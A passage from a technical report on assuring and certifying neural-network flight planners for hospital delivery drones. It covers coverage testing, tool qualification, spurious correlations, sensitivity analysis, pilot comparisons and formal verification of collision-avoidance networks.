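Data coverage and behavioural tests could both miss a rule that applies only to drone 7. Suppose a network receives the drone's number as an input, and drone 7 had a faulty sensor that under-reported energy use throughout the training period. The network may learn to predict low energy use for that drone. The drone's number isn't an ODD parameter, so the data could still fill every bin. The tests would also pass if few of them involved drone 7 or if they used readings from the same sensor. In conventional code, an unexplained `if` statement for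 drone 7 would show up in a review or as an untested branch. In the network, the same rule may be spread over thousands of weights that also contribute to correct predictions.

Neuron coverage wouldn't find this rule either, because the units involved could be active on every flight. It can find unintended functions in units that never switch on when the developer runs all the training data through the network. In the energy network, the third unit is one of these. Removing it changes none of the results on the training data and, in this example, corrects all the wrong predictions. The check takes little effort and is worth making, but a network with no idle units can still contain unintended behaviour.

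Part of the disagreement is about what "unintended" means. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's list uses "unintended behavior" to mean the output for an input outside the ODD. By that definition, the hospital's rule that the planner returns no route for such inputs already deals with the problem. But drone 7's flights, like the windy flight with a heavy payload, are inside the ODD. DO-178C's concern with unneeded code is broader, because the code could run under any conditions.

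Luettig and colleagues list how to mitigate unintended behaviour among the open research questions. Formal proof can rule out bad outputs over a whole range of inputs, but only the kinds that someone has thought to specify. Otherwise, the developer has to accept that the network may contain unintended functions and limit their effects, which is the purpose of the "innocuity" argument and of a plan checker.

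The weakness of structural coverage for neural networks matters more at some assurance levels than at others. DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage at level D, so this weakness was no formal obstacle to the cruise-level network that Collins Aerospace developed for pilots. At level C, a single test might satisfy the requirement for statement coverage, but it would give an authority little reason for confidence. The hardest case, MC/DC at level A, is mostly hypothetical for networks at present because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially not accept machine learning at levels A or B. Conventional software around the network may still need a higher level, and MC/DC works as well for that software as it always has.

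### Checking the program that will fly

The program that runs the network is conventional software, so the developer can trace it, test it and measure its coverage in the usual way. Cima and colleagues would also verify execution time, memory use and whether the network still performs as well as it did in development.

DO-178C also calls for tests with abnormal inputs, which could expose a fault in the energy network. Computers often represent a missing or invalid reading as NaN ("not a number"). Any calculation with NaN gives NaN, and the comparison `z > 0` is then false. If the headwind reading is missing, all three units stay off and the program predicts 30%, its value for calm air and no payload. The earlier test missed this fault even though it covered every line of the code. A requirement to reject missing readings would prevent this fault, and a tester could check that requirement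 without knowing machine learning.

The developer must then show that the network in this program matches the trained one. The two can differ even if nobody makes a mistake, because a different processor may add numbers in a different order, and the order affects rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Storing the weights with fewer digits changes the results much more.

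In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for evidence of a network's performance during training, after training, and after its conversion into an executable form. EASA's objective LM-06 similarly requires applicants to document each conversion and show that it doesn't make the network's behaviour worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the draft ED-324 standard leaves the comparison of the trained and converted networks until the network is part of the complete software or system, because tests of individual items can't show that the two match.

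The simplest way to compare the original with the version on the drone is to run both on the same inputs. If they agree exactly on every possible input, all the earlier test results also apply to the drone version. If they can differ slightly, the developer needs to know the largest possible difference. Suppose the requirement allows an error of 5 percentage points in predicted energy, and the two versions never differ by more than 0.2 points. Any test that the original passed with an error of 4.8 points or less will also pass on the drone, but the developer would have to repeat the others. Testing sample inputs gives only the largest difference found so far, so guaranteeing the 0.2-point limit requires an analysis of the arithmetic or a proof.

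A small difference in predictions can have a large effect on a route. If the original version predicts that the drone will land with 10.1% of its charge and the converted one predicts 9.9%, one planner will accept the route and the other will reject it. The tester should therefore include many cases close to the limits and, as with the optimal solver, compare the routes' costs rather than their paths.

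A developer can make the comparison easier by keeping the conversion simple. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) cites ACETONE, a programming framework for machine learning in safety-critical systems. It generates plain C code from a trained network, and engineers can analyse the code's worst-case running time in advance. A later change of processor could still alter the results or the timing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would then expect an analysis of which objectives the applicant must meet again.

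### Which tools need qualification

Qualification shows that a development or testing tool is reliable enough for a particular use. DO-178C determines whether a tool needs it, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out how to do it. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. The rigour ranges from tool qualification level 1, the strictest, to level 5, and depends on the harm the tool could do and the assurance level of the software:

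| What the tool could do | Example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | Code generator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies skipping other work | Network coverage tool used to justify fewer simulations | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error | Ordinary code coverage tool | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For an ordinary coverage tool, level 5 is fairly easy to reach. The developer writes down what the tool must do and tests it, for example on programs with known gaps in their coverage. DO-178C doesn't require neuron coverage, so a developer who uses a tool like ADEPT only to look for ideas doesn't have to qualify it, but one who presents the score as evidence does. The optimal solver that checks the hospital's planner needs similar attention, because a fault in the solver could let a bad route pass and could also have affected the routes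 that the network learned from.

The software that trains a network is more difficult to qualify. It sets the weights, so it can clearly insert an error. At assurance level C it would need tool qualification level 3, which requires evidence about how the tool itself was developed. A developer could hardly produce this evidence for PyTorch, a large open-source package that many researchers use to train networks. A developer can avoid qualifying a code generator by checking the generated code against the design, but nobody can check a network's weights against the requirements in the same way.

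EASA's objective LM-03 requires applicants to identify the training environment, but they need to qualify it only if they claim credit for it. For example, a developer who argues that a network is safe because the training software reliably produces safe networks would have to qualify that software. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training software as little as possible and concentrate on verifying the finished network. Applicants then don't have to qualify PyTorch, but their tests of the finished network must catch any error that the training software introduced.

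## When a learned planner acts on details a pilot would disregard

A network can make accurate predictions while relying partly on irrelevant details. The hospital's planner might pass every test of predicted energy use and still be influenced by the drone's number or the order in which the dispatcher entered the closed zones, both of which a pilot would ignore. Such details usually have little effect, but when two routes are almost equally good, a small effect can decide which one the drone flies.

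The word "minima" can refer to minor factors like these, but it can also refer to local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves, although a very different solution would be better. Suppose a route passes to the left of a tower. Moving it further left makes it longer, and moving it right brings it too close to the tower, so the planner stops there, even if passing on the right would cost 10% less. Training can also stop at a poor local minimum, where no small adjustment of the weights reduces the error. A planner stuck at a local minimum may have weighed every input correctly. The remedy is to start the search from several places or compare the result with an optimal solver's.

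Operating minima are published limits that a pilot must respect. If the hospital's lowest permitted visibility is 1,500 metres, a reading of 1,490 metres rules out the flight. A developer who trains a planner to ignore small differences must exempt these limits, preferably by keeping them in conventional code.

### How a trivial input decides a route

Suppose the correct costs of two routes are 100.0 for A and 100.3 for B. The network has learned to add 0.5 to the cost of A when the drone's number is 7, although the number has nothing to do with the flight.

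| | Route A | Route B | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cost | 100.0 | 100.3 | A |
| Planner's estimate for drone 7 | 100.5 | 100.3 | B |
| True cost if B has a hidden risk | 100.0 | 110.3 | A |

The planner sends drone 7 along B. If the cost function includes everything important, this is harmless, because B's cost is only 0.3 higher. In general, if the planner's estimate of the difference in cost between any two routes is off by at most $\delta$, the route it chooses has a cost at most $\delta$ higher than the best one.

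Now suppose that B goes through a gap between buildings where gusts bring down one drone in 1,000, and the cost function leaves this out. If losing a drone counts as 10,000 units, the omitted risk adds 10 units, so B's cost is 10.3 units higher than A's instead of 0.3. A planner that ignored the drone's number would also have chosen B if B had a slightly lower calculated cost than A, so the developer mainly needs to correct the cost function. But the planner repeats the error whenever drone 7 flies to this clinic. At ten flights a day, the hospital should expect to lose a drone in the gap about every 100 days.

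The limit of $\delta$ applies only to planners that compare the costs of whole routes, so it doesn't cover a policy that outputs one command at a time. With such a policy, a slightly different command early in the flight could take the drone round the other side of a building, with no limit on how much worse that route might be.

### Where the undue weight comes from

A common cause is spurious correlation, where two things occur together in the training data although neither causes the other. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a network that learns to drive a car from human drivers and whose input includes the dashboard. The brake indicator comes on when the driver brakes, and a driver who is braking usually continues for a moment, so the network may learn to brake in response to the light instead of a hazard ahead.

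*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) measured the same problem in a simulated drone. A network learned to fly through forests by imitating about 5.5 million moments of expert flight. Its inputs included the camera image, the goal and the last velocity command. On expert flights set aside for testing, its typical error was only 0.02 metres per second. When it flew the drone itself, it failed all 60 missions, crashing on about half and running out of time on the rest.

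To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from another moment. Replacing the last command changed the network's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by 0.01. The network was mostly repeating its last command. The expert's commands change so little from one moment to the next that repeating the last one is almost always correct in the recorded data, but a drone that only does this won't turn to avoid a tree.

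A planner that revises routes in flight can copy the current route, whereas one that works before take-off has no previous command to copy. If keeping the current route is correct in 98% of the training examples, a network that always keeps it will be right in 98% of them but will never reroute around a new airspace closure.

In reinforcement learning, the policy's own behaviour can create the correlation. Suau (2025) explains in *Breaking Habits* that a policy may learn to rely on patterns that hold only along its usual paths. For example, a drone that always passes a water tower just before turning towards the clinic may learn to turn at the tower, and then miss the turn when it approaches from another direction. Suau found that a common training technique, which scores each action relative to the policy's usual performance, reduces this problem.

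#### Equally accurate networks

The training data may also leave open how a network should use its inputs, so several networks can fit the data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 policies to drive a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The policies learned from the same examples and differed only in their random starting weights. An exhaustive check showed that 82 of them behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Yet they used their inputs differently. Some were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's east–west position, and others were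 the reverse. The researchers then gave five of the policies more jobs, with these chances of completing them all:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

No test with five jobs could have distinguished these policies. The study doesn't establish that the different sensitivities caused the different failures, and a taxi on a small grid is much simpler than a drone over a city. But a developer who has trained one planner that passes every test should train a few more with different starting weights. Flights for which the planners produce different plans are good candidates for further testing.

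More reassuringly, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models that perform well stay close to the best available model's performance after a small change in conditions. However, the proof is about overall performance, so two planners could both satisfy it and still choose different routes for the same flight.

#### Small terms and near-ties

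A cost function can give minor terms too much combined influence even if each one's weight is reasonable on its own. Suppose route A is better than route B by 4 units for risk to people below, while ten minor terms, such as the number of turns, each favour B by 0.5. The minor terms add up to 5, so the planner chooses B. A pilot would probably choose A without considering the minor terms. The developer could make the planner compare routes on the serious terms first and use the minor ones only when the routes are nearly equal on those.

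Removing every small term would be a mistake, though. In *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025), a road planner without its steering penalty produced a path that weaved from side to side. A single term can also determine the whole route. *Lane-Level Route Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) shows a planner taking a longer route once the penalty for changing lanes is high enough.

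A planner that revises its route in flight can also have trouble when two routes are nearly tied. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "tie-break thrash", in which a robot has two nearly equal ways round an obstacle and tiny changes in their estimated scores keep reversing its choice. A drone might turn back and forth in front of a building and use up its battery, even though each new plan is reasonable by itself.

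It is unclear how often drone planners face such close choices. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports that a ground vehicle's alternative route had a cost per unit of distance only 5.9% higher. But that route was also longer, so the difference in total cost was larger. Parallel city streets could produce routes much closer in cost.

### Testing what the planner responds to

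In a sensitivity analysis, the tester varies inputs or cost weights over plausible ranges and records how the route changes. If each run takes a second, trying 20 drone numbers on 1,000 flights takes less than six hours. The tester should record both how often the route changes and how much worse the new route is. Measuring obstacle clearance, population and exposure to gusts separately helps, because a risk missing from the cost function won't show up in the total cost.

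*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* shows why several performance measures are useful. Its 2025 experiments gave simulated drones false positions that made obstacles seem further away. The main effect was unnecessary detours, and few missions failed outright, so counting only failures would have missed most of the effect. Clearance from obstacles also changed more under the less robust policies.

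#### Changing one input at a time

Changing a single input makes it easy to see what caused a difference. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) did this with a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. The network performed poorly in the early morning, and its errors also depended on the clouds. The researchers suspected shadows, which a pilot looking for the centreline would pay little attention to. They removed the clouds, varied only the time of day, and compared results with and without shadows.

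Paul and colleagues report a similar effect of lighting on a runway-alignment network. When trained only on morning images, the network had a squared error about 45 times as large at night as in the morning. Training on images from all conditions reduced that ratio to about five. Some of the remaining difference may be unavoidable, since a runway is harder to see at night.

However, changing one input at a time can miss errors that appear only when inputs change together. The three-unit energy network from the previous section is accurate for a headwind of 5 metres per second and a payload of 0.5 kilograms. It stays accurate if the tester raises only the headwind to 12 metres per second or only the payload to 1.5 kilograms, but raising both exposes the 24-point error. The tester should therefore also vary related inputs together.

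#### Feature attribution

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. SHAP, a popular method, compares the output with the output for a reference input and divides the difference among the inputs. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) applies SHAP to a network that steers a drone around obstacles. Across 20 simulated flights, the most important input for steering was the angle to the goal, as a pilot would expect.

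He and colleagues used an empty scene with the goal straight ahead as their reference input. For this input, the network commanded a right turn of about 4 degrees per second, although a pilot would fly straight. SHAP can't explain this turn because it explains only differences from the reference. They also acknowledge that some of their explanations "don't make sense".

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. For typical neural networks, someone who uses SHAP or a similar method called integrated gradients to decide whether a small change in an input would affect the output can't in general do better than guessing. A score of zero doesn't mean the input has no effect. Suppose a network's predicted cost depends only on temperature, and is 100 at both the reference temperature of 0 °C and 20 °C, but 105 at 21 °C.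 At 20 °C the score for temperature is zero, even though one more degree adds 5 to the cost.

Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model many times with altered inputs can work better than attribution. This suits a flight planner, which is quick to run. Attribution still helps in choosing which inputs to alter first. For small networks, *VeriX* (2022) offers a stronger kind of explanation by using formal proof to identify the parts of an image that matter.

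#### Required relations between inputs and outputs

A developer can require some outputs to change in only one direction as an input increases. The hospital, for example, requires that predicted energy use must not fall as the headwind rises. The three-unit network breaks that requirement. With a payload of 1.5 kilograms, its prediction falls from 48.5% to 32.5% of a charge as the headwind rises from 8 to 12 metres per second.

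A developer can require that an irrelevant input never change the planner's output and that a relevant one change it only in the right direction, but neither requirement catches a minor factor with too much weight. A planner that adds 50 units to a route's cost for every extra turn would pass a test that more turns never lower the cost, but it would still send drones on strange detours to avoid turning. The developer would also need to set a limit on the size of the effect.

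#### Removing inputs and rebalancing data

If the drone's number is irrelevant, the simplest remedy is to remove it from the inputs and retrain the network. This works less well when other inputs carry the same information. When Lee withheld the last command, the network copied the drone's measured velocity instead and still failed every mission.

Lee also had the expert label the situations that the policy itself flew into, then retrained the policy on them. This produced the first successes, on 21% of 180 missions. A later version without the last command or the velocity as inputs no longer copied either one, but it was less accurate and succeeded on only 13%. The last command still had some influence because another part of the system continued to receive it, so developers should repeat the replacement tests after removing an input.

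Another approach is to correct the data. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, upwards or sideways depending on whether another book lay on top. It often pulled sideways when the background was white, because white backgrounds and sideways pulls had appeared together in its training examples. Finding the examples responsible and rebalancing the data raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. A different method, which compared failed attempts with successful ones, wrongly identified the book on top as the cause.

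#### Switching margins

A switching margin stops a planner from changing route unless the new route is better by a set amount. If the estimated cost of each route can vary by 0.5 in either direction, a margin of 1 will keep these variations from sending the drone back and forth. However, the drone may stay on a route that is up to 1 unit worse than the alternative.

The margin shouldn't apply to safety limits. If airspace closes ahead, the drone has to change route even if the new one scores far worse. A margin also can't help with the first plan before take-off, when there is no current route to keep. For that plan, the hospital could use a previously reviewed route as the default and change it only for a clear improvement.

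### Comparing the planner with pilots

Pilots can notice when a planner gives undue weight to a detail that nobody thought to test. In a blind review, pilots see several routes for the same flight without knowing which one the planner chose. Whoever runs the review should first measure how often the pilots agree with each other. If two pilots choose the same route in only 70% of close cases, a planner that agrees with them 70% of the time is doing as well as a third pilot. Showing the pilots some flights twice, with an irrelevant detail changed, would test them the same way as the planner.

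The most detailed comparison with a pilot's judgement is in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, in which Costello, Jewell and Xu analysed 2017 and 2018 tests of a system that chose landing sites for a UH-1 helicopter. The system's developers wrote its rules by hand, so the tests aren't evidence about machine learning, but they show what a comparison with a pilot can reveal.

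In the first phase, under controlled conditions, the system made 33 landings and met all the requirements. In the second phase, at a Marine Corps base in the California desert, it made 46 landings. It treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle, including small shrubs and tumbleweeds that a pilot would have known the rotor wash would blow away. At one site, Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags. The system counted them as obstacles and chose another spot, so the safety pilot took over.

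The system also did not account for things that a pilot would have considered. It stopped searching once it found a spot that met its rules, and in the first phase it chose one too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Costello and colleagues recommended adding a cost function so that it keeps searching for a better spot. They concluded that the system was unsuitable for the mission, and the senior officers they consulted all agreed, although none of its decisions would have been unsafe.

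One test pilot judged all the flights and knew which decisions were the system's, so the comparison wasn't blind. Because the rules were explicit, the engineers could trace the problem with the shrubs to the 11-inch threshold. With a learned system, they might have found the same behaviour but had no single number to change.

Little direct evidence exists on learned drone route planners. Lee's study is the closest, but it tested, in simulation, a policy that steers from camera images. The other measurements come from runways, roads, robot arms and simple simulated worlds. They show that networks can rely on irrelevant details, but not how often a delivery drone would take a worse route because of one.

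### When the pilot is wrong

A planner that disagrees with a pilot may be right. EASA lists the limits of human understanding among the challenges of machine learning, and a network may detect a real pattern too weak for a person to notice. For example, slight increases in energy use on several flights might reveal a worn motor before any one flight looked unusual.

People also give weight to irrelevant details. *Human Learning of Unknown Environments in Agile Guidance Tasks* (2017) reviews studies in which people preferred routes with a long, straight first section. Some people preferred to travel south, possibly because they imagined north as uphill. Drivers stayed with a familiar route even when conditions changed. These studies weren't about professional pilots, whose training may reduce such biases.

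In the helicopter tests, the pilot wasn't always a better judge of a landing site than the system. Costello and colleagues describe slope as the hardest feature of a site for a pilot to assess from the air, but the system could measure it approximately with a laser scanner. The system also landed successfully in a dust cloud that blocked the crew's view of the ground.

The hospital should therefore settle a disagreement between the planner and a pilot by measurement. If the planner avoids assigning drone 7 to long routes and a pilot sees no reason for this, the hospital could fly drone 7 and another drone on the same route with the same payload, and measure their energy use with a calibrated sensor. If they use the same amount, the planner has learned a spurious correlation. If drone 7 uses more, the planner's choice was justified, but the developer should still replace the drone's number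 in the planner's inputs with a measurement of its motors' efficiency. Otherwise the planner will keep avoiding long routes for drone 7 after a mechanic has fitted new motors.

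## Proving properties of a trained network

A test shows what a network does for one input, while formal verification checks whether any input in a whole region can produce a forbidden output. A verification tool may prove that none can, find a counterexample (an input that does), or run out of time. For the hospital's planner, the region might be every headwind from 8 to 12 metres per second combined with every payload from 1 to 1.5 kilograms, which no finite number of tests could cover.

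### Interval propagation by hand

The three-unit energy network used earlier to illustrate structural coverage is small enough to verify on paper. For a headwind $h$ and a payload $p$, it calculates

$$u_1=\max(0,\,h),\qquad u_2=\max(0,\,p-1),\qquad u_3=\max(0,\,h+4p-14)$$

$$E = 30 + 2u_1 + 5u_2 - 6u_3$$

Suppose the developer wants to prove that the predicted energy use $E$ never falls below 30%, the value for calm air and no payload.

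Interval propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In the region above, $u_1$ is between 8 and 12, and $u_2$ is between 0 and 0.5. The sum inside $u_3$ is between 8 + 4 − 14 = −2 and 12 + 6 − 14 = 4, so $u_3$ is between 0 and 4. The lower bound on the output combines the smallest $u_1$ and $u_2$ with the largest $u_3$, which gives 30 + 16 + 0 − 24 = 22. The upper bound is 30 + 24 + 2.5 − 0 = 56.5.

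Every prediction must lie between 22% and 56.5%. The lower bound is below 30%, so this doesn't prove the property. It doesn't disprove it either, because the calculation used a headwind of 8 for $u_1$ and 12 for $u_3$, and no flight has both.

Cutting the region into pieces reduces this error, because the headwind can't vary as much within each piece:

| Headwind (m/s) | Payload (kg) | Lower bound on the prediction |
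|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 1–1.5 | 34% |
| 10–12 | 1–1.25 | 32% |
| 10–11 | 1.25–1.5 | 33.25% |
| 11–11.5 | 1.25–1.5 | 32.25% |
| 11.5–12 | 1.25–1.5 | 30.25% |

The five pieces cover the whole region and every bound is above 30%, so the property holds.

A solver can also split the problem into cases according to whether each unit is on or off. The sums inside $u_1$ and $u_2$ are never negative in this region, so only $u_3$ could be either on or off. If it is off, the prediction is 25 + 2*h* + 5*p*, which is at least 46. If it is on, the prediction is 109 − 4*h* − 19*p*, which is at least 32.5. Each case is a linear formula, so linear programming can find its exact minimum. Two cases are enough here, but $n$ undecided units can produce up to $2^n$. Current tools therefore use bounds to determine the state of as many units as they can and split only on the rest.

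The proof is correct, but the property is too weak to be much use. For a headwind of 12 and a payload of 1.5, the network predicts 32.5% when the correct value is 56.5%. The hospital requires a stronger property, that more headwind must not lower the prediction, and this network violates it. A solver checks this property by analysing two copies of the network with the same payload and headwinds 2 metres per second apart.

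### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers were exploring neural networks as a smaller replacement for a table of more than 2 gigabytes that gives the best advice for each encounter. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed a prototype with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side.

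Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. The researchers found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was on or off. Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions in at most 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered only three within four hours.

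The researchers then checked ten properties. One was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (a low score is good). Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in 110 hours in total, and timed out on the other four. It also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For another network, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input where the advice was inconsistent with the original table. There had already been signs of this fault in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

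### What tools can do in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets.

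The 2026 competition included 186 checks of ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all of them, proving the property in 139 checks and finding a counterexample in 47. The first 45 results, all proofs, appear to be for the property that took Reluplex 110 hours to check. One of the three tools, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the questions in the main track. Its results on some of the problem sets were:

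| Network's task | Inputs | Checks | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft from generated images | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Predicting the best settings for a power grid | 22–402 | 69 | 68 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Classifying larger photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

The power-grid networks are the most similar to the hospital's planner, because they also imitate an optimal solver whose answers must satisfy hard limits. The competition's format couldn't express those limits directly, so the researchers who proposed the problem added a calculation of each violation to the end of the network. The tools then checked whether the worst violation stayed within a tolerance as power demand varied around a known case. A drone developer could similarly add calculations of clearance and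 battery reserve to the planner's network.

A newer format can express relations between several runs of a network, such as the headwind requirement. Four tools found a counterexample for every check in a new set of 50 monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks. This suggests that networks can easily violate such requirements unless developers train them to meet them.

Verification tools also make mistakes. The organisers penalised answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, including 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. α,β-CROWN had one, and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 checks in one image set, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these checks, but the set contains few cases with known counterexamples,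 so it couldn't reveal many false proofs.

A developer who wants to skip tests because of a proof would therefore have to qualify the verification tool. Another option is a tool that writes out each step of its proof, so that a much simpler program can check the steps. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### From one output to a whole flight

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice, but a sensible first turn can still end in a collision if the next piece of advice reverses it. Choosing the property more carefully partly addresses this. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out when each piece of advice is safe. They then used Reluplex to search for unsafe advice from networks they had trained, and found thousands of counterexamples.

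Proving that a whole encounter is safe requires reachability analysis, which follows sets of situations through time. The analysis starts with all the positions and speeds the aircraft might have. A verification tool finds every output the network could give for that set. A model of the aircraft's motion then gives every situation that could follow a moment later. The analysis repeats these two steps until the encounter ends or the set includes a collision.

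The computed sets can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose gusts push a drone up to 1 metre sideways each second, and its policy corrects half of any deviation. Starting on its path, the drone never strays more than 2 metres, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. But an analysis that uses only the maximum deviation of 2 metres and the maximum correction of 1 metre has to allow for a correction in the wrong direction. Its bound rises to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 metres after the next second and keeps growing. As with interval propagation, cutting the set into pieces helps. With pieces half a metre wide, the bound settles at 2.25 metres.

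Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used this approach to examine every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft's movements stay within set bounds. Loosening the bounds made some encounters potentially unsafe. Changing the system's penalties, such as lowering the penalty for issuing an alert, could restore the guarantee.

The analysis can also run backwards from collisions to find the earlier situations that could lead to them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) did this for the ACAS Xu prototype, proving safety under some operating conditions and finding collisions under others. A backward search makes real collisions easier to find, because a forward analysis may report collisions that exist only in its overestimate of the reachable situations.

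The same paper shows how much computing time depends on the method. For HorizontalCAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, an earlier forward analysis took 227 processor-hours to examine 74 million pieces. The backward method took about a minute, with positions rounded to 250 feet and angles to 1.5 degrees. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the backward method's proof covers only a version of the system that rounds its inputs.

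If a planner works only before take-off, the developer can prove properties of the finished route as a single output and rely on the flight controller's own verification for the flight itself. A policy that steers the drone needs reachability analysis. At one command per second, a ten-minute delivery has 600 steps, compared with 60 in a one-minute encounter, and the model used in the analysis must also cover wind and traffic along the whole route.

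### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues avoid solvers altogether in their 2026 study of Safety Nets, which back up small networks with a record of every grid point where they disagree with the original table. The final versions for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS were:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers | 3 of 100 units | 5 of 100 units |
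| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the record of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same table, which contains every input the networks will ever receive. Testing on the training data would normally be a serious error, because it wouldn't show how the networks handle new inputs, but here the developer wants them to memorise the table perfectly. The check also covers all of VerticalCAS's grid, whereas the simulated data in the earlier coverage study left most of its combinations empty.

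Real encounters don't fall exactly on grid points, so the system first rounds each one to the nearest point. It is guaranteed to give the table's advice for the rounded encounter. In HorizontalCAS, the grid's directions are 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft 5,000 feet away could be nearly 400 feet to one side of where the system assumes. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points instead of rounding, which may give different advice. An earlier version of Safety Nets, described by Christensen and colleagues, used solvers to prove agreement across whole boxes between grid points and stored any box where the proof failed. It covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of speeds, and needed 304,000 boxes.

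The study compares its total sizes, 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, with at least 4 GiB for a full ACAS X table. This comparison overstates the saving because the full system distinguishes far more situations. HorizontalCAS, for instance, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the correct advice, with one byte per grid point, would take 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Nets. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VerticalCAS list to about 20 MiB. The study is therefore better evidence that the method gives correct advice than that it saves memory, which has yet to be shown for a full-sized system.

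A network that matches its table perfectly also reproduces the table's faults. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) tested a network that outperformed its table on every measure except the frequency of reversed advice. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision. A Safety Net could have recorded that earlier alert as a mistake and reverted to the table's advice.

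A few numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft but not a map, so most flight planners have no table to copy. Even a crude map of 100 squares, each open or closed, has $2^{100}$ versions, and checking a million per second would take 40 million billion years.

A planner for a fixed set of routes is an exception. The hospital could use its optimal solver to calculate one route to a clinic for each of its 211,200 admissible combinations of conditions. With 20 waypoints per route and 12 bytes per waypoint, the table would take up about 51 megabytes. But then the hospital could take its routes directly from the table and wouldn't need the network.

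### Planners with map-sized inputs

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights and map-sized inputs. Those proofs cover only small changes to particular photographs, some of them to a single pixel, so they don't show that tools can verify a network across a large share of its possible inputs when those inputs are the size of a map. An ACAS Xu proof can cover a large share of all possible encounters because the network has only five inputs, and a solver can cut their ranges into pieces. Halving each of the five ranges produces 32 pieces, while doing the same for VGG-16's 150,528 inputs produces $2^{150{,}528}$.

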